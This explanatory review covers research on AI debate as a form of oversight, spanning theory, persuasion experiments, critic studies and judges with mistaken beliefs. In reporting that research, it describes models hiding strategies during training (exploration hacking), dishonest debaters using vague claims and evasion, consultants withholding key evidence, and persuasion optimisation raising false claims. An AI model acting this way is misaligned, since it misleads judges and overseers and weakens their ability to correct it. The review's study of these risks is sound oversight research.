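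Suppose Alice splits a false claim into four parts, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each part a 75% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is, so she will probably choose a true part, and Bob's estimate for a true part is off by only 25 percentage points. If she hides the flaw among four parts again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 6 points, so she now gains very little from a flaw that neither debater can find.

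The 2025 paper proves that, in this procedure, an honest prover can win against any estimator if she can break her claim into parts that she can solve and that support the conclusion in a *stable* way. It also proves that an honest estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can win on average against a dishonest prover, whether or not her argument is stable. But the bound on the estimator's computation grows by a factor of about eight for each extra part into which the prover splits a claim, so she has to keep the number of parts small.

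Stability means that small doubts about the parts of an argument cannot overturn its conclusion. If each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, for some modest number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds do. To reverse that majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. This gives ρ = 4. An earlier version of the proof defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

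An honest prover also loses if the only available arguments are unstable. This failure is safe, but it means the procedure avoids obfuscated arguments partly by rejecting true claims that rest on delicate reasoning.

### An opponent who only has to sample

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) made Bob's job easier still by giving a simpler procedure for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into parts and states which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one part at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that part.

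If Alice's original claim is false, Bob catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where *d* is the number of rounds. In the drug example ρ is 4, so in a three-round debate his chance is at least 1 in 64. That is low for one debate, but 300 repetitions, each ending in at most one human judgement, would expose her about 99% of the time. Li and colleagues proved that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Their guarantee applies to every individual question, whereas the 2025 result holds only on average. They also proved that no procedure can do substantially better if its only access to human judgement is asking questions and receiving answers.

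Here Bob only needs to understand the argument well enough to know where to sample, whereas in the 2018 theory he had to find the false part himself. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) propose a method without Bob. They object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which is truthful, and that this may not be realistic. In their method, a single model proves its answer to the judge through an exchange of questions and answers. This works when a small share of wrong human judgements would not change the result, or when the source of the judgements has a particular algebraic structure.

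These results weaken the argument that oversight needs two skilled advocates, at least for conclusions that rest on plenty of independent evidence. Many conclusions about safety don't rest on evidence of that kind. A bridge with 40 bearings is safe only if every bearing is sound, so ρ is 40 and one corroded bearing makes the safety claim false. Random sampling would usually miss that bearing. For claims like this, the judge still needs either the whole argument in writing or an opponent who can find the weak point.

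### The skills that appear in the proofs

Depending on the procedure, a debater in these proofs has to solve problems, break an argument into parts, find a wrong step, choose the step that decides the dispute, or know how confident to be. No proof requires emotional appeal, a confident tone or an attractive style, and none could, because the judge is a program or a source of yes-or-no answers. Its answer to a question such as whether 943 is prime does not depend on how eloquently a debater argues.

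Irving and colleagues ran one experiment in 2018, a debate without words about images of handwritten digits. Two programs were given the full image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. Each revealed three inked pixels to the judge, an image classifier that received no other part of the image. The judge identified 88.9% of digits correctly from the debaters' pixels, compared with 59.4% from six random pixels, so choosing evidence well was enough to improve its accuracy.

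It was also enough to mislead. Most of the successful lies passed a digit off as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably because debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest debater could not point to a blank space where an 8 would have had ink. The liar showed only genuine pixels, just as the bridge consultant quoted only genuine documents, so removing a model's rhetoric would not stop it from deceiving.

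Barnes and Christiano treated several familiar rhetorical skills as problems that the rules of debate should prevent. Their dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, so the researchers required each side to state explicit claims. Some used vague words and decided later what they had meant, so a new rule let the opponent question an earlier copy of the debater that had not seen the later rounds. (With human debaters, a teammate who had not seen those rounds could stand in for the copy.) A model that had never learned to be evasive or ambiguous would be no worse at the kind of debate these theorists have in mind.

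Two other abilities, explaining an argument and predicting what the judge will accept, are harder to classify. A judge that is a program can check a step without an explanation, but a human judge may need one, and an expert who finds the flaw but can't get her to see it will lose. The 2023 proof assumes that debaters can accurately predict what the judge will accept. If the judge is perfect, this amounts to knowing the right answer, but if she is fallible, it also includes knowing where she makes mistakes, which a debater could use to manipulate her.

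### How people differ from the ideal judge

Human judges are biased toward what they already believe, but they can also fail to understand an argument or lose track of it. Irving and colleagues imagined a dispute about one lemma in a proof thousands of pages long. The debaters might reduce the dispute to a single logical inference, but that inference could still contain terms the judge has never met. A judge might also understand any three consecutive statements in a debate but lose track of a hundred.

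The rules create other difficulties. In the ideal game, a debater can win by exposing one flaw in the opponent's case, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for leaving any argument unanswered. A judge used to ordinary debates may let one moving point outweigh a flaw the other side has proved. Many real questions also require weighing several pieces of weak evidence together. People do this badly, and a debate about one disputed point does not obviously help them do it better.

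Some judges don't pay attention. Barnes and Christiano got poor verdicts from the online workers they first recruited, so they introduced a screening test. Judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly. They also had to get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debates would still be beyond their knowledge.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras left open whether their 2023 results survive a judge who is consistently wrong about some questions.

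### What a safety case needs from the debaters

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) to find out what developers would have to establish before they could rely on debate. Their sketch covers an AI agent that does AI research in an offline data centre. Developers give the agent a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the data centre.

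The developers would need to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
2. When both debaters play that well, the agent's answers are wrong in no more than a small, known fraction of cases.
3. The error rate will stay that low in use, because the developers keep training the agent through debate while it works.
4. Errors at that rate are too few to cause an unacceptable outcome, such as a successful effort to sabotage the research.

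The second claim holds only if obfuscated arguments cannot defeat the debate procedure and judges make no large systematic errors. Judges' random mistakes matter less, since they should cancel out over training. The fourth claim holds only where a few bad actions can do little damage. Before developers use a paper from the data centre, a version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the developers accept it only if it passes every time.

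The first claim is the most relevant to persuasion. According to UK AISI's sketch, the main threat to it is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training cannot reinforce them. For instance, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it does not want people to know about. Nobody yet has a reliable way to rule this out. Training the model to hold back when arguing would make this harder, because a weak reply could then come from either deliberate concealment or trained reticence.

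The sketch also includes a second copy of the system, which talks to the developers and helps them plan research. Buhl and colleagues list persuasion of the researchers among the dangers to consider for that copy, and would have the developers monitor its conversations for attempts to manipulate them. The same underlying model therefore has to use its best arguments in a debate and not manipulate the people it advises.

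## Do more persuasive debaters lead judges to the truth?

The proofs don't show whether the persuasiveness that experimenters measure helps a real judge. Most of the evidence that it helps comes from Khan and colleagues, who had AI models debate questions about short stories before AI and human judges in late 2023 and early 2024. The AI judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. But when a single consultant replaced the two debaters, the judges became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive.

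### Stories that the judge has not read

The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test based on long texts. Khan and colleagues used its science-fiction stories, which are typically about 7,000 tokens long (around 5,000 words). They kept only difficult questions on which every reader with unlimited time had found the correct answer and thought it unambiguous. One debater argued for that answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one.

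Both debaters had the story, but the judge did not. This hidden-evidence setting simulates a future in which AI systems know things their overseers don't. An AI judge could be the same model as the debaters, and then it lacked only the story.

A judge who has not read the story cannot recognise an invented scene, so judges relied heavily on the software that checked quotations against the text. Debaters could still write whatever they liked outside the quotations.

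The word limits were meant to stop debaters from raising their ratings by padding, since AI judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse. Debaters told to write 300 words earned higher ratings than those told to write 100. Consultants again got twice the debaters' limit, so the judge never read more than 900 words. AI judges also favoured answers based on whether they were listed first or second, so they read every debate twice, with the answers' order swapped the second time.

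### Picking the argument that the judge will like

Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them, mostly by using a method called *best-of-N*. The debater writes N versions of its argument, and a separate model picks the one it predicts the judge will find most convincing. Like the judge, this model is not shown the story or told which answer is correct, so it selects only for the judge's approval.

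In another method, a model criticised the draft and the debater rewrote it, but this helped less than best-of-N. For GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model in the experiment, the gains from best-of-N levelled off at about 16 versions.

The researchers applied these methods in different amounts to four language models, producing 20 debaters of varying strength. They gave each debater an Elo rating based on a Swiss-style tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo, which paired debaters with similar records to reduce the number of matches. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on a separate set of 400 questions, and the judge's accuracy rose with the debater's rating. The same trend appeared when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were the judges.

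For the human experiment, the researchers recruited 30 people and kept the 21 who tended to agree with the other judges and explained their verdicts well. Choosing the most accurate judges would have required an answer key, which developers won't have when they need debate. In the main test, the researchers collected 953 verdicts on 47 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo picking the best of 16 arguments for both debaters and consultants.

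| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI (GPT-4-Turbo) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |

With two answers to choose from, 48% is no better than guessing. Debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between an AI judge with no help and one that could read the story, while consultancy closed very little. Human judges came close to the accuracy of someone who had read the story. They also had a fairly good sense of when they were right. Verdicts they gave with at least 75% confidence made up 65% of the total and were correct 94% of the time. A developer could use those verdicts and send the others to someone else.

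Letting the human judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since a judge can use questions to steer the debate towards whatever she is unsure about.

### The gap between arguing for the truth and arguing against it

Each debater in the tournament also received two separate ratings, one for defending true answers and one for defending false ones. The difference between them is the debater's correct-side advantage in Elo points. In self-play, the copy with the true answer meets the copy with the false one, so the Elo formula gives the judge's accuracy directly:

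accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−advantage/400))

For an advantage of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 0.64. The judge would be right 64% of the time. Four imaginary models show what this means for persuasiveness:

| Model | Rating with the true answer | Rating with the false answer | Advantage | Judge's accuracy in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | −25 | 50 | 57% |
| B | 325 | 275 | 50 | 57% |
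| C | 50 | −50 | 100 | 64% |
| D | 100 | −100 | 200 | 76% |

Model B is 300 points better than Model A whether it argues for the right answer or the wrong one, and it would beat A in about 85% of debates. Yet a judge who listens to two copies of B is no more accurate than one who listens to two copies of A. Model D is no more persuasive overall than A, but it would be far more useful because it is more persuasive when it argues for the right answer.

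So the arithmetic doesn't imply that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate. The evidence for that is that, among these particular debaters, those with higher overall ratings tended to have larger advantages. The AI judges' accuracy of 76% corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points, and the human judges' 88% to about 350.

The ratings also show that an uneven match can mislead the judge. If B defends the false answer against A, the judge picks the true answer only 19% of the time. A limit on persuasion that lowered both of a model's ratings by 100 points would not change the judge's accuracy in self-play, but accuracy would fall if the limit lowered the rating for true answers more than the rating for false ones.

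### The same method with no opponent

Khan and colleagues also used best-of-N on consultants. As N rose, consultants assigned the false answer improved more than those assigned the true one, and the judge became less accurate. The researchers suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending correct answers but poor at defending wrong ones, so selection had more room to improve the false cases and also let the model try deceptive approaches.

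In the bridge example, the consultant assigned to argue "yes" might write 16 replies. One admits that the works order covers only the north end, and another quotes the order without mentioning that limit. A picking model that has not read the records would probably choose the smoother reply, and the officer would never learn about the south end. In a debate, the picking model chooses Debater A's reply the same way, but it also chooses the one of Debater B's 16 replies that is most damaging to A, which may well be the one about the south end.

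Part of this asymmetry follows from how consultancy works. A debater's average win rate in self-play is always 50%, but a consultant's can be as high as 100%, even though the consultant is wrong half the time. If the judge believes the consultant 90% of the time, then even if she believes it every time it is right, she must also believe it 80% of the time it is wrong, so her accuracy can't exceed 60%. If she always believes it, her accuracy is exactly 50%.

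Khan and colleagues found that their AI judge was overconfident, especially when it listened to a consultant, so a more sceptical judge might have been misled less. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges became more accurate when debaters were trained to win, but found no such relationship for consultants. The evidence that persuasion helps judges when there is an opponent is therefore stronger than the evidence that it always harms them when there isn't.

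Human judges were less gullible, but they had trouble for the same reason. They were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. The researchers read all of these failures and found that in 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the consultant to reveal the key evidence. A judge who asks for contrary evidence and gets none cannot tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it.

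### What the persuasive debaters did better

In the debates that people judged wrongly, the most common cause was a weak performance by the debater with the true answer. In 67% of them that debater had chosen its quotations badly. Often the story contained a passage that proved the answer or refuted the other side, and the debater did not use it. In 26% it had failed to respond properly to its opponent. Inattentive judges contributed to 25%. (A verdict could have several causes.)

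This is good evidence that the honest side has to be skilled, as the theory predicts. The missing skill was mainly finding the right passage, and persuasive debaters in the tournament were better at this too. GPT-4-Turbo quoted the story more reliably than the weaker models, and within each model, the more heavily optimised versions used more verified quotations. Selecting for the judge's approval seems to have worked partly because it favoured checkable evidence, which the judge was told to trust.

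Khan and colleagues tested this by removing either the quotations or the argument around them. When GPT-4-Turbo debaters could argue but not quote, the AI judge was less accurate, because the debater with the false answer could lie more easily. When they could only quote, the judge was much more accurate than in a normal debate, which suggests that arguing in their own words had mostly helped the debaters who were wrong.

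So removing most of what people call rhetoric might improve a debate about a short story. The researchers kept the arguments because they make debates more natural to read and closer to how people use language models. Quoting alone also has limits, since in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. If Debater B could only quote, it could show the officer the inspection report and the works order, but she would have to notice for herself that one mentions both ends of the bridge and the other only the north end.

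### Persuasion about politics

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute's earlier project, reports a less comfortable result. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them of a particular position, with no opposing debater. The researchers measured persuasion in much the same way as in the later experiments with champion debaters.

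The researchers then checked 466,769 factual claims the models made. A language model with web search rated their accuracy, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. But several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

One of these was a form of best-of-N. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the predictor chose one. The first row of the table shows the effect on two open Llama models, and the other rows show three more comparisons.

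| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasion (Llama) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Training on persuasive past conversations (Llama) | +0.3, possibly chance | +4.9 |
| Telling the largest Llama model to make up information | −0.7, possibly chance | −2.5 |

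Of eight persuasive strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values, giving the person many facts and pieces of evidence was the most effective. It was 27% more persuasive than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. But telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use this strategy also lowered the share of its claims that were accurate to 62%, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

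The false claims were probably a side effect of making more claims. Telling the Llama model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, and among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were not more persuasive. Persuasiveness depended on how many claims the model made. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation had about 6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A model pushed to produce more facts seems to get more of them wrong, and a person in conversation has little chance to check them.

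When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same conversational training, however, the larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate. Khan and colleagues also found that a debater's rating depended more on the choice of language model than on best-of-N. Greater general ability may make a model both more persuasive and more accurate, but whether selecting for approval also improves accuracy depends more on whether false claims are penalized. The most advanced commercial models did not follow this pattern. In one of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate.

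### Can the two results be compared?

The two projects used much the same optimisation method, but one found that it led judges towards the truth, while the other found that it led models away from it. The opponent may explain the different results, but the studies also differ in several other ways.

Khan and colleagues measured accuracy by whether the judge chose the right answer, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured it by the share of a model's claims that were true. A debater could lead a judge to the right answer with several false claims, or to the wrong one without making any. Most of the 707 political positions also have no correct answer, so nobody can say whether the participants who changed their minds moved closer to the truth.

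Another difference is that a judge is trying to find the correct answer and knows that the debaters are trying to win, whereas the participants in the political study were only having a conversation.

The reading experiments also used software that showed the judge which quotations were real, so inventing one did little to help a debater. In the political conversations, an invented statistic looked the same as a real one. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, their judge became less accurate even with an opponent present. The software therefore explains part of the good result.

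Giving the political chatbots an opponent, or their users a fact-checker, would distinguish between these explanations. Of the setups in the reading experiments, consultancy is the most similar to the political study, and in both, selecting for approval can make results worse. These findings are a reason to be careful about the persuasiveness of a model that talks to the public without an opponent, but not a reason to make a debater less persuasive when it has an equally good opponent and its evidence can be checked.

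### How much the title claims

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* makes a strong claim in its title, and many people will remember only the title. Soon after the paper appeared, one reader objected that the title could make AI policymakers think persuasion is always good. The reader suggested changing "leads" to "led", so that the title would describe the result of one set of experiments. Another reader thought the title was normal for the field but that the abstract should have said more about the conditions.

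The paper's own results support this objection, since persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. Citing the title as a reason to make chatbots more persuasive leaves out this finding, which is the one that applies to chatbots.

Khan and colleagues called the rise in accuracy with debater strength only "weak evidence" that debate between ideal players would produce the truth. Their debaters had information that the judge lacked. Future systems may also reason better than their judges, and debate has given mixed results in tests where the judge has the same information as the debaters. In their experiment, debate also depended on evidence that software could verify. A short story is a convenient source because it is complete and nobody disputes its wording. A debate about a scientific question may need hundreds of papers, and a model may make correct claims that it cannot trace to any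 source.

The researchers also worried that the models may have been unusually bad liars, because all of them had been trained to give honest answers. Some conceded when they had to defend the false answer. The advantage of arguing for the correct answer may therefore come partly from that training and only partly from the nature of debate. With models willing and able to deceive, this advantage might be much smaller, and judges would then be less accurate however persuasive the debaters were.

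The link between persuasiveness and accuracy is also less well established for human judges than for AI ones, because the tournament ratings all came from AI judges. To see whether people reacted the same way, the researchers showed them debates by two weaker models, a version of Claude 2.1 rated 79 and a version of GPT-3.5 rated −60. The GPT-4-Turbo debaters in the main test were rated 141. People were less accurate with both weaker models than with GPT-4-Turbo, which fits the claim. But they were about equally accurate with the two weaker models, despite the 139-point gap in their ratings. Khan and colleagues took this as a sign that people and AI models differ in what persuades them.

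That experiment used different questions from the main test, and the weaker models were presumably also worse at understanding the stories. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen with a model that read as well as GPT-4-Turbo but was less skilled at persuading people, which is the kind of model a developer who limited persuasion would be trying to build.

Other research gives the claim some support. Khan and colleagues report that Michael and colleagues used AI debaters on the same kind of question in 2023 and found no benefit, as one would expect if those debaters were too weak. Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in 2024 and again found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though by less than earlier studies had reported.

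### When a stronger critic adds little

In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a way of training models, ran experiments to try to find out which debater's skill matters. One model proposes a solution to a problem, and a critic argues that the solution is wrong. In some versions the proposer then replies. A weaker model, the judge, estimates the probability that the solution is correct. The problems were programming tasks, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs, and the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

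For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which cost about $500. The judge gave its opinion of every combination, so the researchers could calculate what would happen if the proposer chose its most convincing solution from any number of attempts and the critic chose its most damaging critique. They could strengthen one side without changing the other, which self-play does not allow. They then checked whether the chosen solution was right, a measure closer to what developers want from training than the judge's accuracy is.

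With no critic, picking the solutions the judge liked best had mixed effects. On the visual puzzles, it raised the share of correct solutions by about 20 percentage points. On the programming tasks, the judge approved more solutions but fewer of them were correct, so the proposer was winning because of the judge's errors. Adding a critic stopped this, even when the critic wrote only one critique instead of choosing its best from several.

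Strengthening the critic made almost no further difference on any of the three kinds of problem. A reply from the proposer helped on the programming tasks and the visual puzzles but hurt on the proofs. Selecting the best replies again added little. Elasky and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about tasks whose answers a program can check, and suggested that an answer, a critique and a verdict may be enough.

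If this holds more widely, debate needs a competent opponent but gains little from making that opponent as persuasive as possible. A moderate limit on persuasion might then harm debate less than the reading experiments imply. But Arcadia Alignment did not test a worse critic than normal. Its ordinary critic was already a much stronger model than the judge, so there may have been little to gain from improving it. The main experiments covered only 28 problems, and the researchers described their results on the critic as inconclusive. They think a better critic may start to matter once the proposer has had far more practice at getting past an ordinary one.

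A follow-up analysis suggests that extra critiques help mainly by evening out the judge's random errors. Averaging the judge's opinion over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal. Choosing the most damaging critique helped noticeably only on the programming tasks, and only when the proposer could reply.

Stronger critics did make a difference on five of the ten programming tasks, where they were better at finding an input that the program got wrong. One program was supposed to calculate how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a star with a centre and two outer points, the right answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first outer point, one step to return, and three more on average to reach the other. The program's answer was 6. A weak critic tried this case, also got 6, and admitted that the program had passed. The judge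 gave the program a 59% chance of being right. When a stronger critic tried the same case, got 4, and said that the program had failed, the judge lowered that chance to zero.

Arcadia Alignment counts the second critique as a successful counterexample, and the program does fail on that input. But the critic's answer was also wrong, and the judge, which had to give a one-word verdict without working anything out, accepted it. The same judge might accept a wrong calculation as proof that a correct program fails.

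## Does debate still help when the judge sees all the evidence or starts with a wrong belief?

Debate has helped judges less consistently when they see all the evidence or start with a wrong belief than when the evidence is hidden from them. In the short-story experiments, only the debaters had read the story, so a debater could help the judge just by quoting the right passage. A council officer who has the complete bridge records doesn't need that help, but she may still need someone to point out what the records imply. If she already believes, wrongly, that the bridge is sound, she also needs a reason to change her mind.

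### Mixed results, 2022 to 2024

The earliest tests with people found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about science-fiction stories like those Khan and colleagues later used. Each argument came with one to three passages from the story, and writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 online workers who could open the story but had only 90 seconds with it. They were more accurate with the selected passages than with the story alone. Adding the written arguments brought no further gain, and judges were most accurate when they saw the passages without the arguments.

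Those writers never replied to each other, which might explain the result. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes per decision. When judges had little incentive to abstain, they answered correctly 72% of the time with the arguments and counter-arguments and 75% of the time without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Poor writing probably wasn't the reason debate didn't help, since the researchers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

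In 2023, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge and used skilled human debaters, and this time debate helped. Kenton and colleagues note in their review of this work that debate did not help when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

Kenton and colleagues then ran a much broader test in 2024, using only AI models. Three of their nine tasks hid a text from the judge. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task when the experimenters assigned the consultant's answer. A harder test is whether debate beats a judge who answers alone. On the hidden-text tasks it did for every judge except the weakest, although all the judges did better still when they could read the text themselves. On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, the result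 depended on the judge:

| Judge (the debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro) | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Somewhat higher |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from the debates, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging debates between copies of itself. The two judges between them in capability are the most like a person overseeing a more capable system, and they gained little or nothing. Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary training is partly responsible, because it gives models far more practice at answering questions than at judging debates.

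When the consultant could choose which answer to defend, the judge believed it about as often when it chose wrongly as when it chose correctly. In open debate, where an opponent argued against the chosen answer, the judge rejected many more of the wrong choices but also more of the right ones.

Stronger debaters improved the judge's accuracy less than they had in the short-story experiments. When the judge couldn't see the source text, its accuracy rose with the debaters' Elo ratings. When nothing was hidden, the debaters' ratings were closer together and the judge was about equally accurate with all of them. Every debater was more persuasive when arguing for the right answer, but this advantage did not clearly grow as debaters became more persuasive overall. Kenton and colleagues called the evidence weakly promising for debate.

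### A critic is useful if it knows more than the judge

In May 2026 Elasky and colleagues offered an explanation for some of these failures. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, all with answers that a program could check. A proposer wrote a solution and defended it, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison without a critic, the proposer still defended its own solution, so it did not have to argue for an answer it considered false.

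They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong solutions. If 70 out of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41. The last column below gives the change in macro-F1, in hundredths.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change when a critic takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
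| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4, possibly chance |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2, possibly chance |

All the critics were better at checking solutions than at producing them, even in the two pairings where debate failed. But this helped the judge only when the critic was also better than the judge at telling good solutions from bad ones, as in the three successful pairings. In the other two, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this, so the critic had nothing useful to add.

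The judge also had to check what the critic told it. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and recorded whether it had worked through the problem itself. In the successful pairings, judges did this in at least 91% of debates. The gpt-oss judge did it in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. Once a critic had spoken, this judge tended to summarise the disagreement instead of settling it. An officer with the bridge records could make the same mistake if Debater B told her that the works order covers only the north end and she merely noted that the debaters disagreed, without opening the works order to check.

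The critic lacked an advantage and the judge failed to check in the same two pairings, so this experiment cannot show which matters more. Five pairings are also too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues describe their explanation as a hypothesis. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14 points to about 7.

Replacing that pairing's judge with a stronger one supports their explanation. The new judge, which was the same model as the debaters, had a macro-F1 of 0.84 with a critic, close to the old judge's 0.83, but 0.81 with only a consultant, up from 0.69. The benefit of debate shrank to about three points because the judge could now find most of the errors itself. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic made no clear difference to the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse.

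Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected hardly changed. Approving a wrong solution is the more important error to prevent when the verdict is used as a reward.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Judges who saw only the solution and that statement gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94–99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues had also found that three rounds were no better than one. But the last round decided the bridge debate, because Debater A did not produce the works order until its rebuttal. A programming solution is complete from the start, so a critic can attack its weakest point immediately. Rebuttals may matter more when debaters can introduce new evidence during the debate.

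### People who begin with the wrong answer

A judge's existing beliefs can be an obstacle even when she has the evidence. Carro and colleagues tested this in 2026 with ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and computers that perform a billion billion calculations per second. They analysed answers from 507 people across five experiments.

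Each participant first chose between two general statements, such as that supersonic aircraft exist or that they don't. They then chose between two more specific ones, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research and gave up. After reading three rounds of debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, they answered the specific question again. Among the 92 people who did this, the share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is the headline result. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant instead.

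| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58, then 68 | 57, then 73 |

Participants in the debate group gave up 19 of their 54 wrong answers but only 4 of their 38 right ones. If they had only been guessing again, they would have given up right answers as readily as wrong ones, so the debates moved people toward the right answers, though most of those who started out wrong stayed wrong. The final accuracy of 53 out of 92 is not impressive, because a group guessing between two answers could easily match it. The debate group also had more room to improve because it started below half. Among the 45 participants who held the false *general* belief, the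 share answering the specific question correctly rose from 20% to 44%.

Participants held these beliefs weakly, with an average starting confidence of 58 out of 100, and many had probably never thought about the question before. Much of the debate's effect may have come from giving them new information. In the debate about supersonic flight, one side mentioned that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other argued that a government cannot ban something that doesn't exist, which seems reasonable to a reader who doesn't know about Concorde. No software marked which facts were genuine, so readers had to decide whom to believe. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to overturn an existing belief.

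Confidence rose most after consultancy, where accuracy did not improve. After a debate, confidence was a better guide to whether an answer was correct. Carro and colleagues pooled the people who had read debates with those who later discussed them in groups. Overall, 61% of their post-debate answers were correct, compared with 74% of the answers given with a confidence of at least 75.

Combining several people's answers produced the best results. The researchers sorted existing responses into 72 groups of three, each from people who had read the same debate. Majority voting within these groups raised accuracy from 43% to 62.5%, and weighting votes by confidence raised it from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate in a chat room did not help. Before the discussion, 63% had the right answer, compared with 62% afterwards, but they became more confident.

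### AI judges with beliefs to defend

AI judges did not show the same improvement. They answered most questions correctly before the debate, and debate sometimes made them less accurate. GPT-5.2 went from 85% to 90% correct, while Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

Carro and colleagues gave judge models a false general belief by writing it into their instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 13% of the specific questions correctly before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. It is hard to tell how much these figures show about correcting mistaken beliefs, because the instructions told the judge to answer from the assigned point of view but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its view may just have been following the first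 instruction.

AI judges also discussed the debate in panels. On panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges who had been right gave up their answer 26% of the time, while minority judges who had been wrong switched to the right answer 18% of the time. The gap was similar on panels of seven. The judges who had been right gave way more often even though they had been more confident.

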